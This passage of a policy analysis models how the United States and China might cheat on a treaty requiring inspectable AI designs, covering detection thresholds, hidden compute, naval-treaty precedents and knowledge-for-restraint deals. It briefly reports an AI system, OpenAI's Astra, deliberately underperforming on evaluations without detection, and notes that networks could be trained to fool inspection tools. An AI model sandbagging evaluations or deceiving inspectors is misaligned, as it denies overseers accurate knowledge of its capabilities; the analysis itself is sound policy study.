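Cheating on a very light tax would be worth about the same to the leader and the laggard. As the tax rises towards the gap between them, each increase adds more to the laggard's payoff from cheating than the one before, because a small advantage changes the odds most when the two sides are nearly level. The leader already has an 88% chance without cheating, so cheating can add at most 12 percentage points.

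The more sharply capability decides the contest, the more abruptly the laggard's gain from cheating rises with the tax. With m = 2, a laggard gains 0.10, 0.48 and 0.96 by cheating under the three taxes, while the leader never gains more than 0.02. If the stronger side always won, the laggard would gain nothing by cheating until the tax exceeded the gap, and everything once it did.

If the leader thinks the laggard is already cheating, it would expect obeying a tax of 4 to cut its own chance from 88% to 12%. Cheating as well would win back those 76 points, the same amount the laggard had gained. A heavy tax therefore gives a leader little reason to cheat first but a strong reason to cheat if it suspects its rival is cheating.

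### A leader that wants to dominate

The result reverses if the leader wants a dominating margin and not just first place. Suppose it succeeds only if it is ahead by at least M, so its chance of success is f(Δ − M). With a gap of 2 and an M of 4, that chance is 12%, and cheating under the three taxes adds 0.15, 0.38 and 0.76, the same gains the laggard had in the table. A laggard that wanted only to avoid domination would already have an 88% chance of doing so, and cheating would add only 0.07, 0.10 and 0.12.

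An M of 4 means a lead of 55 to one, which is extreme. But with an M of 3, or 20 to one, the leader still gains 0.23, 0.46 and 0.68. A laggard deciding how closely to inspect the United States would want to know whether "dominance" in American policy means staying ahead or getting much further ahead.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose cheating brings a gain g if nobody discovers it in time and a loss L if somebody does. With a detection probability of p, the expected payoff from cheating is (1 − p)g − pL. Obeying is at least as good when:

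p ≥ g / (g + L)

L is in the same units as g, so an L of 0.5 means that getting caught is as bad as a drop of 50 percentage points in the chance of prevailing. At that L, deterring the laggard takes detection probabilities of 23%, 43% and 60% for the three taxes in the table, while deterring the leader takes only 13%, 17% and 19%.

The next table applies the formula to the compute penalties discussed earlier. It assumes a leader six months ahead and effective compute that grows 15-fold a year, which makes Δ about 1.35. L is again 0.5. The 25% penalty is only an illustration, and the hundredfold penalty comes from small models.

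| Computing power a legible system needs | Laggard's gain | Detection needed | Leader's gain | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times (readable reasoning) | 0.04 | 7% | 0.03 | 6% |
| 2 times | 0.14 | 21% | 0.09 | 15% |
| 100 times (weight-sparse networks) | 0.76 | 60% | 0.20 | 29% |

The detection condition is a standard result in the theory of inspection games, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces to arms control studies of the 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a state that gains d from an undetected violation and loses b from a detected one. It also applies the theory to ticket inspectors in Munich, where a passenger has no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. A city with a large fine therefore needs few inspectors. States have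 no comparable way to impose a penalty on a nuclear power worth many times what it hoped to gain.

False alarms raise the threshold because they make obeying less attractive. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state with probability α, and the accusation lowers its payoff by c, the probability of detection must be at least (g + αc)/(g + L). For a laggard under a tax of 2, a 20% chance of a false accusation that lowers its payoff by 0.3 would raise the requirement from 43% to 50%. Legibility inspectors might make false accusations often, since they would have to judge whether a system was understandable as well as whether it existed.

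If false alarms also hurt the inspecting side, it may be tempted to stop checking a rival it trusts, and the rival could then cheat safely. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector solves this problem by publicly committing to an inspection plan before the other side decides what to do. A treaty could do the same by fixing the inspection schedule and the standard of evidence.

### What a cheat has to lose

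An L of 0.5 may be too high for a laggard. If the leader responds to a violation only by leaving the treaty and bringing back its own opaque systems, the laggard returns to the 12% chance it had while it obeyed, so cheating leaves its relative position no worse. Even if the leader could take away all 12 percentage points, the three taxes would require detection probabilities of 56%, 76% and 86%. Any larger L must come from something other than rank, such as trade sanctions, the risk of war or the loss of whatever safety the treaty provided.

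A heavier tax may also reduce L, because a state that wants capable AI for its own economy regains more capability when the treaty collapses. If L fell from 0.5 to 0.3 under a tax of 2, deterring the laggard would require a detection probability of 56% instead of 43%.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint by Gan (2026), models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 in an open race, while a country that secretly advances and succeeds gets 3.2. A country caught cheating falls back into the race, so g is 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and L is 1.5 (2.5 − 1). A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Most of L (0.9) comes from the shared risk of catastrophe, which is lower under a pause, and the other 0.6 comes from saved development costs. Gan assumed these payoffs rather than estimating them.

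The danger of a race can give both states a reason to sign. But if the race is dangerous enough, the threat to return to it stops being believable, which protects a state that cheats. When Gan replaces his mild illustrative risks with those of the scenario behind his model, a race that starts at the beginning of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then do better to keep waiting than to restart the race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research.

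### How long a violation lasts

The gain from cheating also depends on how long it goes undetected. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of each year always finds a violation, and the violator's gain grows steadily until then. Without earlier checks, L must be as large as the gain from a full year of cheating to deter it. Adding one check halfway through the year cuts the required L by half if the check never misses a violation. A check that misses half of all violations cuts it by a third if held at the best time.

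For a laggard under the heaviest tax in the first table, the required L is 0.76 without the extra check, 0.38 with the perfect check and 0.51 with the unreliable one. These figures assume the cheat's advantage ends on discovery. If the leader needed three months after discovery to bring back an opaque system, the advantage could last nine months instead of six, and the required L with the perfect check would rise to 0.57.

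Assuming that the gain from cheating builds up steadily makes sense if AI confers economic or military benefits month by month. But if a brief period of superiority could decide the rivalry, inspectors would have to find the violation before that point. *Timely inspection and deterrence* includes this deadline, which it calls the "critical time", in an inspection game.

Gan's model has a similar deadline. Discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, and the other side has w months in which a response would still work. The condition for deterrence becomes:

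m ≥ ln(1 + g/L) / w

At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch the halted leader. Deterring it takes a discovery rate of about 0.032 a month, or one discovery every 31 months on average. The rate can be this low because it only has to make cheating not worth the risk. A follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would accept.

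The window shortens during the pause because both sides keep adding chips while their permitted capability stays the same. After two years, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months. By month 18.9, deterring the follower from cheating would cost more than either country gained from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring would delay that point to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

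A pause is like a tax that rises every month, because the gap between what a state could build and what it is allowed to build keeps growing. A proportional legibility tax would not rise by itself, because both sides could keep improving their systems, but it would rise if opaque designs improved faster than legible ones. For example, if legible systems needed twice as much computing as opaque ones in the first year and four times as much in the second, the tax in the second year would slightly exceed a six-month lead at 15-fold annual growth.

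The closest case in Gan's model to a tax larger than the gap is a pause between two equally capable countries, where any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. He finds that if being ahead is enough to win, no finite amount of monitoring can deter cheating. An agreement between equals can work only if the cheat needs a substantial lead to win.

Aarne and Petrie (2025) estimate when a state would break an agreement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of chips with built-in mechanisms for enforcing rules. If winning is worth at most 1.5 (apparently on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1) and a race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state needs about three-to-one odds of winning before defection looks rational. In the first table, a cheating laggard reaches those odds only under a tax of 4. The leader has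 them at every tax, so by this test it is more likely to defect than the laggard, unless it expects to win without cheating.

### Finding an undeclared system

A cheating state would generally declare a legible system while secretly running an opaque one. It might run the opaque system in a declared data centre, disguised as permitted work, or at a site the inspectors did not know about.

Harack proposes that hardware in declared data centres produce cryptographic commitments, codes that identify data without revealing it. A state would later take its data to a neutral data centre overseen by both sides, which would use the codes to check that nobody had swapped the data and then run the agreed tests. Harack thinks existing commercial technology for private computation is probably good enough for ordinary models, but he would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States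 or China.

This does nothing about undeclared data centres. Satellites and spies can show the broad outline of a rival's computing industry but, according to Harack and colleagues, cannot reliably show what the computers are doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that finding hidden computing is the part of verification most likely to fail as violations require less computing. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one open study, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. At the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 fit in a shipping container.

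Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state concealed its sites. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure for unconcealed sites rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their analysis also stops when somebody finds a violation, so it does not address whether the response would come in time.

Sales records offer another way to find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Its Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI in 2029, assumes the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral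 Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But the team says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

A large hidden site also needs electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Some naval reactors produce that much, so a state might be able to generate the power covertly. Chips' performance per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same amount of power supports more computation over time. Scher and Thiergart rate spies, whistleblowers and interviews as a highly feasible source of further evidence.

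Developers can also divide training among many small clusters, which makes inspections of suspected sites less useful. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether states could hide computing at sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it.

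How much a hidden site is worth depends heavily on the tax. The cheating model assumes that a violator escapes the tax on everything it has, but a secret cluster would hold only part of its computing power. If a state hides a share s of its chips and runs the rest legibly, and a legible system needs k times as much computing power as an opaque one, its effective total rises by a factor of:

1 + s(k − 1)

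Suppose s is 1.5%, the share of chips that Plan A leaves untraced. If legibility doubles costs, the hidden cluster adds only 1.5% to the state's capability. Under a hundredfold tax it makes the state about 2.5 times as capable. For a laggard six months behind, those are gains of about 0.002 and 0.19 in its chance of prevailing. (This illustration treats capability as a simple sum, although one very capable system might be worth more than many weaker ones.)

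A heavy tax is therefore hard to enforce. Deterring cheating takes a higher probability of detection, and a violation small enough to escape detection can still be worthwhile. A light tax is worth evading only on a scale that would be difficult to hide, as long as inspectors can also verify what the declared chips are doing.

### Overweight warships

The naval treaties between the world wars gave states a similar opportunity to cheat on design. Besides setting a 5:5:3 ratio for total tonnage, the Washington treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It limited cruisers to 8-inch guns and, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, to 10,000 tons. These limits let navies keep building warships, but not the best ones their engineers could design.

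Several navies exceeded the limits. Italy's Zara-class cruisers weighed more than 11,000 tons and had belt armour about 150 millimetres thick, compared with 70 on the earlier Trento class. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons so that six would fit into its remaining allowance, but they weighed about 11,000. Germany had agreed with Britain to observe the 35,000-ton limit, but built the battleship *Bismarck* at nearly 42,000.

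These violations gave modest advantages. If fighting power rose in proportion to weight, a ship 19% over the limit, like *Bismarck*, would have a 54% chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent, a gain of only 0.04 in the cheating model. The extra weight did not always help. The *Mogami* and her sister ships were so heavily armed for their hulls that they suffered structural damage, and Japan had to rebuild them. The Zaras' thicker armour could not stop 15-inch shells, and British battleships and destroyers sank three of the four ships in one night in March 1941.

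Rivals sometimes noticed violations but did little. Accounts of the Italian cruiser *Gorizia*'s repairs at Gibraltar in 1936 say that British dockyard staff found her well over the limit, yet the British government did not raise the matter publicly. The British Admiralty largely accepted Germany's figure for *Bismarck*. Britain and the United States did respond to the *Mogami* by building large cruisers of their own, but they were responding to its 15 guns, which Japan had announced, and not to its concealed weight.

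In 1938, Britain, France and the United States suspected Japan of building battleships above 35,000 tons. When Japan refused to say whether it was, they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. Until then the penalty for getting caught had been close to zero, which helps explain why navies risked cheating.

The worst offenders all had smaller navies than Britain, as the model predicts. Some of the first American treaty cruisers were hundreds of tons under the limit because their designers had been so careful. But Italy, Japan and Germany also wanted to overturn the existing order, which may explain their conduct better than naval rank does. The leading navies also bent the rules. The United States listed two converted aircraft carriers at 33,000 tons each when they displaced about 36,000, relying on a clause that allowed extra weight for protection. The naval historian H. T. Lenton estimated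 that the British cruiser *Kent* had reached about 10,600 tons as war approached.

Warships should have been easier to check than AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies and found that arms control almost never succeeded where a technology was both hard to tell from its civilian version and used throughout the economy. Warships are widely used but easy to recognise, so states could rely largely on their own intelligence to monitor them. Even so, the Admiralty misjudged one battleship's displacement by nearly 7,000 tons. AI inspectors could miss a good deal too, because an opaque AI system can run on the same chips as a legible one, in the same building.

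The naval record covers only small violations. Japan also wanted ships like the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the treaty limit, but it began building the *Yamato* only in November 1937, after it had openly left the treaties. A laggard facing a heavy legibility tax could also openly leave an agreement before exceeding its limits, and inspections would not prevent that.

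## Whether different terms could bring both sides to sign

Most of the refusals so far are responses to one offer, in which both states accept the same rule and get nothing else. Negotiators could change the rule, limit how long it lasts, or pay one side to accept it, though each change also gives somebody a new way to cheat. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that the United States should take unequal deals more seriously, because a rival with different strengths may never want the same limits.

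### Different rates for leader and laggard

A laggard that can't spare the computing power for legible systems might sign if its tax rate were lower. The table uses the earlier example of a leader six months ahead, with effective compute growing 15-fold a year. It compares an equal tax, under which legible systems in both states need twice the computing power of opaque ones, with an unequal tax, under which the laggard's legible systems need only 1.25 times as much. The numbers are illustrative.

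| | Equal tax | Lower rate for the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's lead | 6 months | 3.9 months |
| Leader's chance of prevailing | 79% | 71% |
| Laggard's gain from cheating | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Leader's gain from cheating | 0.09 | 0.12 |

This concession shortens the leader's lead by about two months. In return, the laggard has less reason to cheat, because a lightly taxed state gains little by evading the tax. But the leader has more reason to cheat, so the laggard would want to inspect it more closely than before.

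A treaty would also need a way to set the rates. If they depended on measured capability, each state could lower its rate by appearing less capable than it was. OpenAI's Astra has already shown that it can deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected. Fixed national rates, like the 5:5:3 naval ratio, would remove that incentive, but they would be out of date as soon as the capability gap between the states changed.

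Egel and Vaynman's examples of unequal deals include the Treaty of Versailles, which disarmed Germany, and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In both, the weaker side accepted the limits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a better precedent for placing a heavier burden on the side that has more, because the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it and the United States 846. But both countries ended with no missiles of the kind it covered, so the treaty was also a cap, the kind of rule an AI leader has most reason to refuse.

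### Taxing only the most dangerous systems

A leader might refuse to weaken all its AI but accept a tax on a small part of it. A hundredfold tax on a tenth of a state's computing power would reduce its total capability by only about 10%, using the same addition as for hidden clusters earlier. Both states could keep their best systems for medicine and industry, and they would lose less ground to outsiders.

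Which state bears the legibility tax depends on what the treaty counts as dangerous. A capability threshold would apply to the leader's newest systems first and the laggard's some months later, so for a while only the leader would bear the tax. A rule about uses, such as controlling weapons, would place a heavier burden on whichever state relied on AI more for those uses, whether it was ahead or behind.

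The narrow tax reduces cheating less than its small total burden suggests. A state that cheats still escapes the full hundredfold penalty on the covered systems, and those may be the ones that decide the rivalry. Cheating would also be easier, because opaque systems not covered by the tax would be legal. A state could keep a model just below the threshold and run many copies together, or get approval for an opaque model in hospital administration and then copy it to a military network.

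Trump and Xi's understanding in November that humans should be involved in military decisions is a rule about how AI is used. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and the two have yet to decide which operations count as major.

### Research to lower the penalty

A smaller penalty would weaken nearly every reason to refuse. If the lead stayed at six months, cutting the penalty from a hundredfold to twofold would remove about four-fifths of the laggard's gain from cheating and more than half of the leader's. Both states would therefore gain from joint research into legible designs with a smaller penalty.

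The leader would risk more by taking part, since its researchers might reveal how its best systems work. American and Soviet scientists managed a similar risk in the Cold War. Egel and Vaynman note that joint experiments changed both governments' views of what their instruments could measure about nuclear tests. The scientists were studying measuring tools, so neither side had to hand over a warhead design. AI researchers could likewise develop inspection tools on open-weight models, several of the best of which are Chinese, without using either country's secret systems.

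Even that would help a state cheat, because a state that knew exactly how an inspection tool worked could train a network to produce misleading results. Either side could also share its failures and keep its successes secret.

### Joining late and leaving early

A laggard that fears permanent second place might sign if the rule applied to it later. In the six-month example, a leader that accepted a twofold tax alone would be 1.9 times as capable as its rival, instead of 3.9 times, until the laggard joined. The leader's sacrifice would be temporary unless the laggard reached a decisive system during the delay or never joined. The laggard could also use the delay to build a stock of opaque systems, much as Eisenhower considered adding nuclear tests to the Hardtack series before a testing halt.

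Both states could instead start with a light tax and raise it as inspection improved. They would then gain least from cheating while inspectors were least able to catch it. This seems the safer way to phase in the tax, although it would postpone most of the benefits of legibility.

An expiry date would help a laggard that hoped to negotiate better terms later and a leader that feared losing ground to outsiders. But the treaty would weaken as the date approached, because a state caught cheating in the last month would lose only a month of cooperation. Each side could also prepare opaque systems to switch on the day after it expired. Deciding on renewal well before then would reduce the first problem but not the second.

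Withdrawal clauses involve a similar compromise. A short notice period lets a state quickly return to opaque systems if it catches its rival cheating, but it also lets a cheating state leave as soon as it is ready. Egel and Vaynman recommend penalties that don't require anyone to leave. Since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, agreements between Washington and Moscow have set up joint commissions to settle doubts about compliance. The Iran agreement let other parties "snap back" sanctions and lift them again if Iran returned to compliance.

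The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. A laggard that accepts limits in return for a leader's promise therefore needs some protection in case the leader breaks it.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a deal that gives the laggard this protection. Their paper, a preliminary draft dated July 2022, is named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. Under the deal, the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up a dangerous line of research. This is not a legibility treaty, because only the laggard accepts a restriction, but a similar offer might persuade a laggard to sign one.

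In their model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which produces a discovery with probability ν. Each discovery that advances the leading state has a probability θ of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then gains τ in every later period and the loser loses κ. Research also has a probability φ of causing an accident, in which each state loses λ.

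Ordinary discoveries are valuable too, each worth α per period. The states split α equally if both have the discovery, and if only one has it, that state gets the whole α.

Under the deal, the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, which wins the race. The laggard does no research. If the leader withholds a discovery it owes, or the laggard starts research, both sides return to racing permanently.

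The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader experiments and the laggard receives technology that the leader has already tested.

### Why cash can fail

If the leader paid in money instead, it would go on making discoveries while the laggard paused its research. The gap would grow until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would anticipate this and resume research just before that point. The leader, expecting that, would stop paying a little earlier, which would give the laggard reason to resume earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every payment back to the first, so neither side signs. A single large payment at the start fails too, because the laggard can keep the money and race.

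Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader always has a reason to honor the deal. A subscription to the leader's AI would probably not have this effect, because the laggard could use the system without learning how it worked. Its ability to compete would decline much as it would under a cash deal.

Knowledge has its greatest advantage over cash as a form of payment when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far away. In other cases both work, and sometimes only cash does. If discoveries are rare, for example, the gap grows so slowly that a laggard can expect payments to continue for a long time.

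### A gap that is neither too small nor too large

If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop racing, with or without a deal. If they are worth more, it will do research for their immediate benefits, however far behind it is. In that case, a deal may be possible only when the gap between the two sides is in a middle range, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

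In one example from the model, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. A state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery each period, and each discovery at the frontier has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it refuses the deal because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is two behind, both states accept. If it is three or more behind, the leader refuses to share what it knows because it is likely enough to win without the deal.

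If κ falls from 4 to 1, the laggard will accept at any gap, but the leader will refuse at every gap. Higher stakes can help by making the leader worry about a more distant rival. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, the two sides won't reach a deal at any gap. If accidents are harmful enough, the leader may share with even a very distant laggard, just to stop it experimenting.

Four to eight months does not correspond to any particular number of discoveries, so the model can't be used to tell whether the United States and China are in the middle range. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, China resembles the laggard that refuses because the gap is too small.

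The deal also guarantees that the leader reaches the breakthrough first. A Chinese government that thought American dominance would be a disaster might turn it down whatever it was offered. The deal would be more attractive to the laggard if the leader also accepted the legibility tax and used shared knowledge only to compensate the laggard for the extra burden.

### Cheating on a knowledge deal

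Stafford and Trager test whether the deal holds when one state can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's discoveries, but it can't openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose it. Under some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader never agrees to share. Under others, the laggard complies without monitoring because the breakthrough is probably far away or accidents are too likely or too damaging.

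In another version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't tell when it is owed one. The leader therefore has to share discoveries on a fixed schedule. If bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share, the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, and the deal collapses even though both sides were honest. Such a deal can still work if ordinary discoveries are moderately frequent and valuable, and each is unlikely to be the breakthrough.

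In each version, only one state is unable to monitor the other. The problem would be harder if both rivals could cheat unseen. A leader might also meet its schedule with discoveries that were no longer useful, which can't happen in the model because every discovery is equally valuable.

### What the nuclear bargain shows

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building nuclear weapons within a decade.

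The superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967. Article III of the final treaty requires inspections to avoid hampering economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the superpowers added these promises.

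Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in nuclear nonproliferation. Some countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers had reason to offer them a deal, while most were far enough away to accept one. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

The historian Dane Swango rejects this account. He argues that the United States was not committed to helping countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it shared civilian technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of help was still essential to winning other countries' support, whatever Washington intended.

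The civilian nuclear help offered under the bargain may also have undermined it. Some studies find that countries receiving this help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made the danger obvious, most major suppliers began requiring recipients to join nonproliferation agreements.

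The case supports the idea that states will accept restraint in exchange for technology, but it resembles the AI rivalry only loosely. The superpowers already had the weapon that others were giving up, and American allies could rely on American protection. China has no such protector and is only months behind the United States.

### Paying in chips

A laggard short of computing power might prefer chips to discoveries. Trump suggested in November that the United States could let China buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Old chips might be a weak incentive, though, since Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they can already buy.

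Like shared knowledge, chips would let the laggard keep threatening to race, and they could also make the race more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The higher the parameter θ, the harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises. The paper's results come from numerical solutions, not proofs.

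When safety is costly, it is better to subsidise the more productive developer, which gets more performance from the same computing power, than to give the same subsidy to its rival. A larger advantage lets the productive developer spend more on safety. Helping the weaker one narrows the gap and gives both a reason to cut corners. In one example, one developer is twice as productive as the other and a subsidy halves the price of computing. Subsidising only the productive developer is best if θ is moderately high, but subsidising neither is best if θ is very high.

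Subsidizing the more cautious developer can also reduce overall safety, and often does if that developer is only slightly more cautious than its rival. To keep up, the rival may cut its precautions by more than the cautious developer can offset. Helping the cautious side is reliably better than helping its rival only when the two have very different beliefs about how hard safety is to achieve, and when only the winner can cause a disaster.

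These results suggest that compensating a laggard with chips could remove some of the safety a legibility treaty was meant to provide. The danger is smaller if safety is cheap. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the less productive one is better. This is a reason to do the joint research before delivering the chips. If China, as the laggard, had learned to get more out of scarce chips, it might also be the more productive developer in the model's sense, and the argument for helping the more productive side would then favour China.

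An enforced treaty would change the model more fundamentally, because neither side could choose to cut its precautions. Jensen and colleagues do not analyze subsidies tied to a promised level of safety, leaving them for future work. Even chips reserved for legible systems would free a laggard's other chips to run opaque systems in secret, so inspectors would have to account for all of its chips.

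Delivering chips in instalments would give the laggard something to lose if inspectors caught it cheating. But the leader could also stop deliveries for unrelated reasons. Beijing would have reason to worry about this, because the United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first AI talks in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Both governments announced the continuing dialogue and the incident channel when Xi visited Washington later that month.

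The American and Chinese accounts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Washington promises the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

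The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that, before the November round, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an outlet linked to Chinese state media, gave a different list of expected topics: how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give more countries a voice. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the governments had set the round for 27 November.

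None of these accounts mentions a requirement to build AI that the other side can inspect. Testing before release comes closest, but a country can test a model's behaviour without changing its design, and exchanging best practices would not give either country access to the other's systems.

Trump has also opposed some terms that might attract a laggard. VOA reports that he does not want to share the American technological lead with China. Just before meeting Xi, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed strict regulation of AI in any form, according to an AFP report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

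Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to hold talks. But he told The Straits Times (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*) that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Incident reporting is a more likely next step. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Yuyuan Tantian also wants consequences for failing to report. Negotiators who agreed to that would have to decide how one country could show that the other had concealed an incident, which is a much smaller version of the inspection problem in a legibility treaty.
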